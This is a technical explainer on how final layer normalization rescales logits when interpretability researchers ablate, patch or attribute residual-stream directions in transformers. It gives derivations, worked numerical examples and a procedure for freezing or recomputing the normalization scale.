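# Final layer normalization as a confound when ablating or patching output directions

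## From the residual stream to the next-token probabilities

A transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models, turns a text into a long vector of numbers. Near the end of the network, final layer normalization divides this vector by a measure of its size. The network then converts the result into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Researchers studying how these models work often delete or replace one part of the vector to find out what that part does. Because the divisor depends on the whole vector, the edit also changes the divisor, which affects every score. Most published measurements of this side effect come from small open models such as GPT-2 and Pythia, though nearly all large language models use final layer normalization.

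A small example shows the problem. A model's vector is (8, 4, 4, 2) and its vocabulary has four words, "the", "Paris", "Lyon" and "Nice", each of which gets its score from one coordinate, in that order. Normalization divides the vector by its root mean square. The squares 64, 16, 16 and 4 average 25, so the divisor is 5 and the scores are 1.6, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. An experimenter who suspects the first coordinate of favouring "the" sets it to zero. The score of "the" drops to 0, as expected. But the squares now average 9, so the divisor falls to 3. "Paris" rises from 0.8 to 1.33 and "Nice" from 0.4 to 0.67, although neither word gets its score from the deleted coordinate.

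In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) zeroed the few last-layer coordinates that take extreme values on most inputs. In Pythia-12b, zeroing 36 of the 5,120 coordinates lowered next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and raised the number of different tokens the model predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates changed almost nothing. They conclude that the extreme coordinates promote frequent tokens, and the unembedding weights support this conclusion. However, zeroing the extreme coordinates also shrinks the final normalization's divisor, but only if it is done before that normalization. Random coordinates are a weak control for this effect because they contribute so little to the vector's norm.

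### The residual stream and the unembedding

At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token. Attention layers, which bring in information from earlier positions, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, then take turns computing something from the vector and adding the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and stress that it is simply a sum. Its value after the last layer, the final residual, is

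x = e + c₁ + c₂ + … + c_L

where e is the embedding and each c is the output of one layer. The sum can go finer. An attention layer's output is the sum of the outputs of its heads, which work in parallel, and a feed-forward layer's output is a sum over its neurons (plus a constant), each neuron contributing a fixed vector times its current activation.

The unembedding matrix W_U maps the normalized final residual to the logits, which are scores for each vocabulary token. In GPT-2 Small, it maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 tokens. Without the final normalization, the logits would be W_U·e + W_U·c₁ + … + W_U·c_L. Each component would contribute to every logit independently of the others, so deleting one would subtract its contribution and leave the rest unchanged.

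### The final normalization

Something does stand between them. Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm:

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + β

μ = (1/n) Σ xⱼ  σ = √( (1/n) Σ (xⱼ − μ)² + ε )

Here n is the number of coordinates, μ their mean and σ their standard deviation, all for a single token position. The gain γ and the bias β are vectors that the model learned in training, ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Many newer models use the simpler RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed on the hypothesis that LayerNorm owes its success to the rescaling and not to the subtraction of the mean:

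RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / rms(x)  rms(x) = √( (1/n) Σ xⱼ² + ε )

If the coordinates of x already average zero, the two divisors are identical. Call the divisor the scale, S, whichever formula it comes from.

Most of LayerNorm is harmless to an analysis by components. The documentation of TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research, gives the algebra step by step under the heading *further comments*. Subtracting the mean removes the part of x that lies along one fixed direction, (1, 1, …, 1)/√n, and this is a linear operation. One can carry it out in advance by centring every weight matrix that adds to the residual stream. The gain multiplies each coordinate by a fixed number, so it merges into the next matrix: W = W_U·diag(γ). The bias passes through the unembedding and comes out as a fixed vector of logits, b = W_U·β. This merging, or folding, alters no output of the model.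 With x now standing for the centred residual in the LayerNorm case, the whole path to the logits z becomes

z = W·x / S + b

Folding cannot remove the division by S because it is nonlinear. Doubling x also doubles S, so the quotient stays the same, whereas a linear map would double its output. The division moves every vector onto a sphere of radius √n, keeping its direction and discarding its length. Heimersheim (2024) notes in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* that once the foldable parts are removed, LayerNorm and RMSNorm are the same operation, a division by one number that the model computes separately for each token.

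### What softmax ignores

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Adding a constant k to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax by exp(k), which cancels. Multiplying every logit by a positive number a changes the odds of token i against token j from exp(zᵢ − zⱼ) to exp(a(zᵢ − zⱼ)). For example, a token one logit ahead of another is 2.7 times as likely; doubling all logits makes it 7.4 times as likely, and halving them makes it 1.6 times as likely. The tokens keep their order, but the distribution becomes sharper if a is above 1 and flatter if it is below 1. A small increase in a raises the probability of tokens whose logits are above the probability-weighted average logit and lowers the probability of those below it.

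Changing S multiplies the term W·x / S by the same factor for every token. The bias b is added after the division and isn't rescaled, so in a LayerNorm model a new scale can occasionally swap the order of two tokens whose logits were nearly equal. An RMSNorm model normally has no bias, so the order stays the same.

Because adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, a single raw logit also has no fixed meaning. Logits of 10 and 12 give the same probabilities as logits of −1 and 1. If both pairs are multiplied by 1.1, their probabilities still match, but the first logit rises by 1 in one pair and falls by 0.1 in the other. Centring the logits, by subtracting their mean over the vocabulary, removes this ambiguity. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which predates the study of transformers, subtracts the mean contribution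 over all classes for the same reason. TransformerLens centres the unembedding weights across the vocabulary once, so the logits they produce are already centred.

A common alternative is to measure the difference between two logits, which cancels any constant added to both. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this measure more than the others. They argue that a component can easily change a logit difference by a fixed amount but cannot easily multiply it, for instance by 1.5. Elsewhere in the same argument they add the proviso "up to layer norm". This is a large exception, because changing the normalization scale multiplies the logit difference. In the four-word model, deleting the coordinate for "the" multiplied the lead of "Paris" over "Nice" by 5/3.

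### Ablation, patching and attribution

Ablating part of a model means overwriting it with something uninformative. Let d be a unit vector in the residual stream. The coefficient of the residual x along d is x·d, which is 8 in the four-word model when d points along the first coordinate.

- Projection ablation sets the coefficient to zero, so that x′ = x − (x·d)d. It takes the first coordinate from 8 to 0.
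- Mean ablation sets the coefficient to its average over a dataset. If the first coordinate averages 7, it goes from 8 to 7.
- Resample ablation inserts the coefficient's value on an unrelated input, perhaps 5 from one text and 9 from another. The experimenter repeats this over many inputs and averages the effects.

The same three replacements work for the whole output of a head or the activation of a neuron, but they can give very different results. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special status inside a network, and *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) notes that setting an activation to zero typically puts the model in a state unlike any that occurred in training. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies between inputs. A coefficient that stays near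 7 on every text therefore looks unimportant under mean ablation but may look vital under projection ablation.

Activation patching is a more targeted intervention that replaces an activation with a value from a chosen second run. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves one layer's output, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces that layer's output with the saved one. If the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that layer's output carries information about the landmark. The two prompts have the same grammar and topic, so the patch doesn't change those.

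The scale used by the final normalization depends on how much of the residual vector a patch replaces. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) studied why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct sometimes uses a word that the prompt forbids, and patched in the residual stream from a run without the prohibition. In cases where the model had obeyed, patching after the last layer raised the probability of the forbidden word by 0.38 on average. A patch at that point replaces the entire final residual, so the scale also comes from the other run, and the result is a state that occurred in that run. Patching one head or one direction produces a vector that mixes the two runs, and its scale may match neither.

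Direct logit attribution involves no intervention. It takes a component's output from an ordinary run, divides it by the scale of that run and passes it through the unembedding:

contribution of cᵢ to the logits = W·cᵢ / S

Suppose that in the four-word model one layer added 3 to the "Paris" coordinate and another added 1. Dividing by the scale, 5, gives contributions of 0.6 and 0.2 to the "Paris" logit, which sum to the actual 0.8. Rana used this method to split up the logit of the forbidden word on prompts where the model strongly preferred that word as its answer. When the model broke the rule, the last feed-forward layer contributed +12.4 logits and the last attention layer contributed −0.8. When it obeyed, they contributed +9.7 and −1.2. This breakdown works only for logits. *IG-Lens* (2026) notes that the same contributions do not add up to a probability, because softmax is not linear.

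### Why the scale became a constant

Direct logit attribution treats the divisor S as a constant, so that a logit is a sum with one term per layer, head or neuron. Researchers can then rank the terms and trace the largest ones back into the model. But S is a function of x, so every component also affects the logits through this shared divisor, and the logit no longer splits into independent terms once that dependence is included.

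Elhage and colleagues left normalization out of their main analysis and justified this in an appendix. They compared LayerNorm with batch normalization, whose mean and variance are fixed after training, so all of it can be folded into the weights. LayerNorm can also be folded in, except for its division step. Because that step multiplies a vector by a single number, they proposed treating it as a variable reweighting of all the paths through that layer. The drawback they noted is that paths through different sets of layers become hard to compare.

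Later work mostly took the simpler approach of holding the normalization scale fixed. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) calls treating the standard deviation as a constant a widely applied trick, and Heimersheim lists three well-known interpretability projects from 2023 and 2024 that froze the scale. The practice remains standard. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) keeps the standard deviation at its value from the forward pass, and *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) does the same with the root mean square. The TransformerLens documentation defends the practice on the grounds that the scale applies to the whole residual stream at once, so for any specific question it "hopefully doesn't matter that much", except for circuits that account for a good fraction of the residual stream's size. *Confidence Regulation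 Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) later described neurons that act mainly through the scale, so the standard method would overlook them.

As bookkeeping for a run that has already happened, the constant involves no approximation at all: S had one value in that run, and the contributions (with b) sum exactly to the logits. The trouble starts when someone reads a contribution as a forecast of what would change if the component were gone. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, separate the two quantities. In the notation used above, with S(x) for the scale of x, they are

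direct logit attribution = W·c / S(x)

direct effect = W·x / S(x) − W·(x − c) / S(x − c)

For the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, the attribution was found to differ from the direct effect by about half the size of the direct effect on average. In the four-word model, if c is the deleted coordinate, its attribution to the score of "Paris" is 0, but its direct effect is −0.53.

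## What removing a direction does to the normalization scale

Deleting the coordinate for "the" in the four-word model multiplied every other score by 5/3. The only property of the deleted direction that affects this factor is its alignment k with the final residual, which is the cosine of the angle between them. k is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to the residual and 1 or −1 if the two lie on the same line.

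### Projecting out one direction

Let ‖x‖ be the length of the final residual x (the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates) and let c = x·d be its coefficient along the unit vector d. Then k = c/‖x‖. The residual is the sum of cd and a remainder x′ perpendicular to d, so by Pythagoras' theorem

‖x′‖² = ‖x‖² − c² = ‖x‖²(1 − k²)

Projection ablation keeps only this remainder. Without its small constant ε, the RMSNorm scale is the length divided by √n, so it shrinks by the same factor as the length:

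S′ = S·√(1 − k²)  S/S′ = 1/√(1 − k²)

S/S′ is the scale ratio. The logits also depend on the direction's footprint, f = W·d/S, which lists the logit changes that one unit of d produces at the original scale. In the unmodified run the direction contributes c·f to the logits. Projecting it out gives

z′ = W·(x − cd)/S′ = (z − c·f) / √(1 − k²)

The numerator is the old logits minus the direction's contribution, and an analysis with a constant scale would predict only this part. Dividing by the denominator then amplifies the remainder. Because k² lies between 0 and 1, the scale ratio is never below 1, whether the direction points with the residual or against it. In a LayerNorm model, z and z′ are the logits without the bias b.

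An alignment of 0.2 gives a scale ratio of 1.02, 0.6 gives 1.25, and 0.9 gives 2.29. In the four-word model, the residual has length 10 and the deleted coordinate is 8, so the alignment k is 0.8 and the ratio is 5/3. Most directions have a much smaller alignment. The squared alignment of a random direction averages 1/n, where n is the number of dimensions. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, so the ratio is about 1.0007.

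A single coordinate can still be closely aligned with the activation if it is much larger than the others. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) derives the factor for this case in video-generating transformers. If one coordinate has size A and the squares of the others sum to E, its presence scales the others by 1/√(1 + A²/E) after RMSNorm, and erasing it removes that factor. This is the same formula, since k² = A²/(A² + E). For example, if one of 768 coordinates is 30 times as large as each of the rest, k² is 0.54, and deleting it amplifies the other 767 by 47%.

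Removing several perpendicular directions at once replaces k² with the sum of their squared alignments. Removing ten directions with alignments of 0.2 each gives a ratio of 1.29, while removing just one of them gives 1.02.

The constant ε has little effect here unless the ablation leaves almost nothing of the residual. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) includes it as a term nε added to the squared length. This term is the same before and after the ablation, so it pulls the ratio slightly towards 1.

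The formula also works for LayerNorm if we first centre the residual and the direction, subtracting from each the mean of its own coordinates, and then rescale the direction to unit length before computing k and projecting. Centring is needed because LayerNorm normalizes only the part of the vector perpendicular to the uniform direction (1, 1, …, 1)/√n, as *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) explains. Without it, the answer can be badly wrong. For example, the vector (5, 3, 5, 3) has an alignment of 0.97 with the uniform direction, so removing that direction in an RMSNorm model would give a scale ratio of 4.1. In a LayerNorm model, removing it changes nothing, because the centred vector is (1, −1, 1, −1) before and after.

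### Replacing the coefficient instead of deleting it

Mean ablation, resample ablation and patching along one direction all replace the coefficient c with some other value m. The perpendicular remainder stays the same, so the squared length changes by m² − c²:

S/S′ = 1 / √(1 + (m² − c²)/‖x‖²)

The ratio is above 1 if m is smaller in magnitude than c and below 1 if it is larger. In the four-word model, setting the first coordinate to an average of 7 gives a ratio of 1.08. Resampling it from a text where it is 5 gives 1.28, and resampling it from a text where it is 9 gives 0.92. Changing the coordinate to 9 therefore shrinks the scores of "Paris", "Lyon" and "Nice", which the projection amplified. Setting m to −c reverses the direction's contribution to every logit without changing the scale.

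The three kinds of ablation change the average squared length over a dataset by different amounts. The average of c² equals the squared mean of c plus its variance. Projection ablation removes both terms, mean ablation removes only the variance, and resample ablation removes neither, because m and c come from the same distribution. If c has mean 7 and standard deviation 1, the average squared length falls by 50, 1 and 0 respectively.

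However, researchers often examine only the inputs on which a direction is most active. On those inputs c is unusually large, and a replacement value from an unrelated input will usually be smaller, so even resampling tends to amplify the logits.

### Deleting a whole component

An attention head or a layer adds a vector h to the residual, and deleting it subtracts all of h, not just the residual's coefficient along h. The squared length becomes

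‖x − h‖² = ‖x‖² − 2x·h + ‖h‖²

Let q be the length of h as a fraction of the length of x, and let k now be the cosine between h and x. Then

S/S′ = 1 / √(1 − 2qk + q²)

Deleting a component from the residual multiplies the normalization scale by the ratio of the residual's old length to its new length. Let k be the cosine similarity between the component and the residual, and let q be the component's length divided by the residual's. The ratio exceeds 1 only if k is greater than q/2. For example, when q is 0.4, a k of 0.5 gives a ratio of 1.15, but a k of 0.1 gives 0.96 because the residual gets longer. Projection is the special case q = k. It gives the largest ratio for a given k, since subtracting any other multiple of the same direction leaves the residual longer.

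*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) states without this condition that ablating a component reduces the size of the activations and so amplifies the remaining components. This is right more often than the condition might suggest, because x already includes h. If r = x − h is the sum of everything else, the condition becomes r·h > −‖h‖²/2. A component perpendicular to r satisfies it, and only a component that opposes r strongly enough fails it. For example, if the other components add up to 10 along some direction and one component contributes −4, the residual is 6. Deleting that component raises the residual to 10, and every other contribution to the logits shrinks by 40%.

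Resampling a component is less likely to amplify the logits than deleting it. Suppose the replacement is as long as h and perpendicular to r. The squared length then changes by −2r·h, so the logits grow only if the original component pointed partly in the same direction as r. Rushing and Nanda (2024) argue in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that this is common. They suggest that model components tend to be correlated, especially where an attention head strongly predicts the correct next token, since other components are probably predicting it too. An output from an unrelated text is unlikely to point the same way. For a head in Pythia-160M, they found scale ratios above 1 in most cases on tokens where the head strongly predicted the correct next token.

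### Two terms in every change of a logit

One formula covers all these edits. For any change of the final residual from x to x′,

z′ = W·x′/S′ = (S/S′)·(W·x/S + W·(x′ − x)/S)

W·x/S is the old logit z. W·(x′ − x)/S is the change in direct contribution, Δ, measured at the original scale. Subtracting z from both sides gives

z′ − z = (S/S′ − 1)·z + (S/S′)·Δ

Rushing and Nanda derive this for an attention head in the last layer. The term with z comes only from rescaling, so it would be there even if the direction had no direct effect on the output. The term with Δ is the expected effect of the edit, multiplied by the scale ratio.

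The rescaling term can matter even when the ratio is close to 1, because the ratio multiplies the whole logit, while Δ is only one component's share of it. Rushing and Nanda give the example of two tokens 10 logits apart, where a ratio of 1.02 widens the gap by 0.2 logits. For comparison, they consider a head's direct contribution significant in many models when it is above 1 logit.

The two terms can also cancel, which for a projection with k = 0.6 happens exactly when the direction supplies 20% of the old logit. Suppose the logit is 4 and the direction contributes 0.8. Subtracting the contribution leaves 3.2, and multiplying by 1.25 brings the logit back to 4, so the direction would appear to have no effect on this token. If the direction contributed only 0.4, the logit would rise to 4.5, and the direction would appear to suppress a token that it actually promotes.

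Estimating an ablation from a gradient does not avoid the problem. Edge attribution patching, a method that Edin and colleagues build on, multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient of the output instead of running the ablation. *Chaos in reason* gives the derivative that such a gradient passes through at an RMSNorm, in a 2026 analysis of reasoning models:

(1/S)·(I − x·xᵀ/‖x‖²)

where I is the identity matrix. The bracket removes the part of a small change that lies along the residual, since lengthening x slightly has no effect after normalization. Applied to the full projection −cd, the derivative predicts a rescaling term of k²·z. The true factor in front of z is 1/√(1 − k²) − 1, which for small k is about k²/2. At k = 0.2 the gradient therefore gives 0.04 where the exact value is 0.02, nearly double. At k = 0.9 the error goes the other way, with 0.81 against 1.29.

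### A worked example

An example model has RMSNorm, no bias and three tokens, "red", "green" and "blue", with logits 4, 2 and 0. Projecting out a direction with k = 0.6 gives a scale ratio of 1.25. The frozen-scale effect is the change in output when S keeps its value from the unmodified run. The recomputed-scale effect is the change when the model recalculates S from the edited residual. Entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, measures how spread out the probabilities are.

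| Direction removed | Scale | Logits | Probability of "red" | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | original | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| No footprint | frozen | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| No footprint | recomputed | 5, 2.5, 0 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| Gives "red" 1 logit | frozen | 3, 2, 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Gives "red" 1 logit | recomputed | 3.75, 2.5, 0 | 0.76 | 0.61 |

If the unembedding maps a direction to zero, ablating the direction with the normalization scale frozen correctly shows that it adds nothing directly to any logit. But the direction also lengthens the residual, so normalization shrinks the logits and the model becomes less confident. Freezing the scale removes this effect from the measurement. Entropy neurons, a type of neuron in the last layer, write mostly along such directions.

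If the direction adds 1 to the logit of "red", recomputing the scale after removing the direction hides part of the loss, and how much depends on the measurement. The raw logit of "red" falls by 1 with the scale frozen but by only 0.25 with it recomputed, so recomputing hides 75% of the loss. The centred logit falls by 0.67 with the scale frozen and 0.33 with it recomputed, so 50% is hidden. The difference between the "red" and "green" logits falls by 1 with the scale frozen and 0.75 with it recomputed, so 25% is hidden.

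These percentages come from a single expression. Let M be the old value of the measurement and C the direction's contribution to it. For any projection, and any measurement that is a weighted sum of logits, the hidden share is

(S/S′ − 1)·(M/C − 1)

M/C is 4 for the raw logit, 3 for the centred logit and 2 for the difference. Rescaling hides the largest share of the loss when the direction supplies only a small part of the quantity. It hides nothing when the direction supplies all of the quantity. If C is larger than M, the hidden share is negative, meaning that rescaling exaggerates the loss.

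The raw logit is the least reliable of the three because M includes its arbitrary offset. If all three logits were 10 higher, the same ablation would raise "red" by 2.25 instead of lowering it by 0.25, even though the probabilities would be the same.

### Which measurements the scale can affect

Recomputing the scale multiplies the frozen-scale logits by one positive number, which is what a user does when lowering a language model's sampling temperature. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, work out the consequences of this operation. As the multiplier β grows, the highest probability rises and entropy falls, unless all the logits are equal. Entropy falls at the rate

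dH/dβ = −β·Var(z)

where Var(z) is the variance of the logits, weighted by the probabilities at that β. In the example the variance starts at 0.63, so a ratio of 1.25 should lower entropy by roughly 0.16 nats. The actual fall is 0.14. A model that is already almost certain of one token has a variance close to zero, so its entropy hardly responds to the scale.

The loss, the negative log-probability of the token that actually comes next, can rise or fall. Projecting out the direction without a footprint lowers the loss from 0.14 to 0.09 if the next token is "red", but raises it from 2.14 to 2.59 if the token is "green" and from 4.14 to 5.09 if it is "blue". *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) reports both increases and decreases in loss when the scale was changed through single neurons, depending on whether the model was initially over- or underconfident.

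Averaging the loss over many tokens can therefore conceal a rescaling. Mattei and Loureiro show that the slope of the average loss is proportional to the gap between a model's actual loss and the expected loss under its own probabilities, which is zero for a well-calibrated model. If "red", "green" and "blue" occur exactly as often as the model predicts, the average loss in the example rises by only 0.02 nats, from 0.44 to 0.46, while entropy falls by 0.14. An experimenter who looks only at average loss could easily conclude that the direction does nothing.

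The side effect can therefore change logits, logit differences, probabilities, entropy and loss. It can't change the top token or the ranking, because multiplying the logits by a positive factor doesn't reorder them. Accuracy, the sign of a logit difference and the text a model writes when it always picks its top token are also the same whether the scale is frozen or recomputed. If any of these changes when an experimenter projects out a direction at the final residual, the footprint caused the change. The bias b weakens this guarantee in a LayerNorm model such as Pythia-12b. Even there, without the bias, rescaling could not have caused the drop in accuracy that followed the zeroing of extreme coordinates.

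Text that a model samples at random is less predictable. Mattei and Loureiro construct a model that generates two binary tokens, and sharpening both distributions can increase the entropy of the pair. This happens because sharpening makes one value of the first token more likely, and the second token is harder to predict after that value.

The ranking guarantee also holds only for edits to the final residual. An edit in an earlier layer passes through that layer's own normalization, and the rescaled vector then enters nonlinear computations. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) compares freezing and recomputing the divisor at such inner normalizations, after zeroing four large coordinates before the attention layers. At each edited site, the frozen and recomputed vectors differ only by a positive factor, but freezing the divisor raised the measured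 average from 4.49% to 15.23% in the smaller of two models and lowered it from 28.91% to 22.27% in the larger.

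## Holding the scale fixed or recomputing it

An experimenter who removes a direction has two final residuals, x before the removal and x′ after it, and two corresponding scales, S and S′. Pairing one residual with one scale gives three combinations besides the unmodified run. The table shows the results for the worked example in which the removed direction has an alignment of 0.6 and contributes 1 logit to "red".

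| Experiment | Residual | Scale | Logits | Centred logit of "red" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | x | S | 4, 2, 0 | 2.00 | |
| Recomputed scale | x′ | S′ | 3.75, 2.5, 0 | 1.67 | −0.33 |
| Frozen scale | x′ | S | 3, 2, 0 | 1.33 | −0.67 |
| Scale only | x | S′ | 5, 2.5, 0 | 2.50 | +0.50 |

The recomputed-scale run shows what the model would output if the direction were missing from its final residual. The frozen-scale run shows what the direction itself adds to the logits. The scale-only run shows the effect of applying the new divisor to an unchanged residual. This effect does not depend on the footprint, so it is the same for every direction with an alignment of 0.6, including one that the unembedding maps to zero.

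It is tempting to treat the frozen-scale and scale-only effects as the two parts of the recomputed-scale effect. But −0.67 and +0.50 add up to −0.17, not −0.33. The missing −0.17 is their interaction. The scale-only run amplifies the whole centred logit by 25%, including the 0.67 that came from the direction. Once the direction is gone, that 0.67 is no longer there to amplify, and 25% of it is 0.17. With Δ again for the change in direct contribution at the original scale,

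z′ − z = Δ + (S/S′ − 1)·z + (S/S′ − 1)·Δ

where the terms are the frozen-scale effect, the scale-only effect and the interaction. At a scale ratio of 1.02, the interaction for a direction that contributes 1 logit is only 0.02 logits. At larger ratios, the effect that an experimenter assigns to rescaling depends on the order of the steps. Changing the scale before removing the direction adds 0.50 to the centred logit of "red", but changing it afterwards adds 0.33.

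Because softmax is nonlinear, the changes in loss from the frozen-scale and scale-only runs do not add up to the change from the recomputed-scale run. If the next token is "red", the loss rises by 0.21 nats in the frozen-scale run, falls by 0.06 in the scale-only run, and rises by 0.13 in the recomputed-scale run.

### How to freeze the scale

1. Run the unmodified model and save the final residual x and its scale S at every token position.
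2. Run the same text again, making the final normalization divide by the saved numbers but changing nothing else. The logits should match the originals up to rounding error.
3. Make the intervention and save the new final residual x′ and its scale S′.
4. Compute the logits from x′ with S, from x′ with S′ and from x with S′.
5. Record all three effects for each token, along with the alignment and the scale ratio.

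If the intervention edits the final residual directly, step 3 doesn't require running the model again, since only the normalization and the unembedding come after that residual.

Step 2 catches errors such as a scale saved at the wrong token position. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces features through an image-generating transformer, uses a similar safeguard. It includes a stored correction in each frozen attention block so that the block reproduces its original output on the original input to floating-point precision.

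Each token needs its own saved scale, even though the standard deviation varies little except at the first token and at end-of-text markers. When Heimersheim set all of GPT-2's normalizations at once to a constant scale averaged over many tokens, the loss either became undefined or stayed far above 20. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.8.

### Choices that change the answer

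An edit in an earlier layer passes through several normalizations, so the experimenter must decide which to freeze. Freezing only the final one removes the last rescaling but leaves the effects of the earlier ones in x′. Freezing all of them also removes those earlier effects, but attention and feed-forward layers then receive inputs of an abnormal size.

Replaying a normalization's whole output is a different intervention from replaying only its scale. At the final normalization, it would restore the original logits. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) replayed whole outputs in layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M after disturbing the residual stream there. This undid 29.9% of the damage to the loss when they had changed the residual's length, and 13.7% when they had rotated it. A rotation doesn't change the length, so at least part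 of the 13.7% probably came from restoring the direction. Results of this kind can't show how much of an effect goes through the scale.

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, and an experimenter can either freeze the old mean or recompute it. Stolfo and colleagues and *DifFRACT* freeze only the denominator. This is the better choice for isolating a footprint. Suppose an edit changes the mean of the residual's coordinates by δ. Subtracting the old mean then leaves δ behind in every coordinate, which adds

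δ·W·(1, 1, …, 1)/S

to the logits. The real model would have removed this part. If the experimenter first centres all the weights that write to the residual stream, δ is always zero and the two methods agree.

In practice, it may matter little whether the mean is frozen along with the denominator. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried both methods in *Conditional Co-Ablation* when searching GPT-2 Small for backup heads, which take over when other attention heads are missing. They scored each search by the chance that it ranks a known backup head above another head, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Freezing only the denominator scored 0.983, and freezing the mean as well scored 0.978.

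Activation patching involves two runs, and the frozen scale can come from either. Using the scale from the run that receives the patch makes sense when the patch is small, because most of the residual still comes from that run. It works poorly when the patch replaces the entire final residual. For example, if the receiving run has a scale of 5 and the other run has a scale of 4, the patched logits equal the other run's logits multiplied by 0.8, whereas recomputing the scale would reproduce the other run's logits exactly.

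When the scale is held fixed, the effect of even a small patch depends on which run receives it. Suppose each unit of a direction adds 1 to a logit before normalization, and the direction's coefficient is 8 in run A, which has scale 5, and 5 in run B, which has scale 4. Patching run B's coefficient into run A lowers the logit by 3/5 = 0.6, while patching run A's coefficient into run B raises it by 3/4 = 0.75.

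### The case for each effect

The main argument for recomputing the scale is that the model does so itself. Anyone who wants to predict how a model will behave after an edit needs to know the edit's effect with the scale recomputed. Freezing the scale would also hide the main effect of an entropy neuron.

However, recomputing the scale mixes in a change unrelated to which tokens the direction promotes, and it makes effects hard to add up. For example, if two perpendicular directions each have an alignment of 0.6 and no footprint, removing either one multiplies the logits by 1.25. Removing both multiplies them by 1.89, more than the 1.56 that two separate amplifications would give. With the scale frozen, the changes in the logits add exactly, whatever the footprints, so a logit can be divided among components.

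The usual objection to freezing the scale is that it creates a state the model never produces. RMSNorm always outputs a vector with a root mean square of 1 (before the gain), but removing a direction with an alignment of 0.6 while the scale is frozen lowers the root mean square to 0.8. This objection is serious in the middle of a network, where nonlinear layers process the vector. Vardhan and Teja list a similar limitation of their own experiment, in which replayed outputs may not match the inputs that later computations normally receive.

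The objection is much weaker at the final normalization because the unembedding is linear. Ignoring the bias b, switching between a fixed and a recomputed scale there is equivalent to changing the sampling temperature, so both methods describe the same ablated model at different levels of confidence. The frozen-scale effect is the relevant one for claims about which tokens a direction promotes, and the recomputed effect for claims about what the model will do without that direction. Reporting both takes only one more multiplication by the unembedding matrix.

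### Two meanings of "direct effect"

Published papers use "direct effect" for both quantities. Stolfo and colleagues use it for the effect with the scale held fixed, meaning that the effect bypasses the change in scale. They call the effect with a recomputed scale the total effect. Baroni and colleagues call the effect with a recomputed scale direct because it bypasses the other components of the model.

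The two papers also differ in what they ablate and what they measure. Baroni and colleagues subtract the whole output of an attention head and measure the logit of the correct token. Stolfo and colleagues set a neuron to its average activation and measure the absolute change in loss on each token, averaged over 25,600 tokens of web text. Rescaling raises the loss on some tokens and lowers it on others, and taking absolute values keeps these changes from cancelling out.

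To find neurons that act through the scale, Stolfo and colleagues compute 1 minus the ratio of direct to total effect. They preferred this to a measure of the scale route alone, which could also pick out a neuron with large weights that strongly boosts a particular token. The scale-only run in the worked example has this weakness, since it gives +0.50 whether or not the direction has a footprint.

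They describe their measure as the fraction of a neuron's effect that the final LayerNorm mediates, but it can be negative. It equals 1 for a direction without a footprint. For the direction that gives "red" 1 logit, with "red" as the next token, the direct effect on the loss is 0.21 and the total effect is 0.13, so the measure is about −0.6. A negative value means that rescaling offsets part of the direct effect.

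### Controls that match the scale

Experimenters often compare removing an output direction with removing a random one, but this comparison doesn't control for the change in scale. At a width of 768 dimensions, a random direction has a typical alignment of 0.036 and a scale ratio of only about 1.0007, while an output direction with an alignment of 0.6 has a scale ratio of 1.25. The two removals therefore differ both in what they take away from the logits and in how much they rescale the rest. If only removing the output direction changes the model's predictions, that doesn't by itself show that the direction matters because of the tokens it promotes.

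Tilting the random direction towards the residual until its alignment is also 0.6 does not solve the problem. The tilted direction contains part of the residual itself, so removing it also removes part of every logit. For an alignment k, the new logits are

z′ = √(1 − k²)·z + random noise

At k = 0.6, the original pattern of logits shrinks to 80% of its size, whereas removing a direction with no direct effect on the logits amplifies the pattern to 125%. The scale ratio is 1.25 in both cases.

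The scale-only run is a cleaner control because it uses the exact scale that the removal produced at each token but removes nothing from the residual. If it reproduces the observed change in entropy or loss, rescaling is enough to explain that change.

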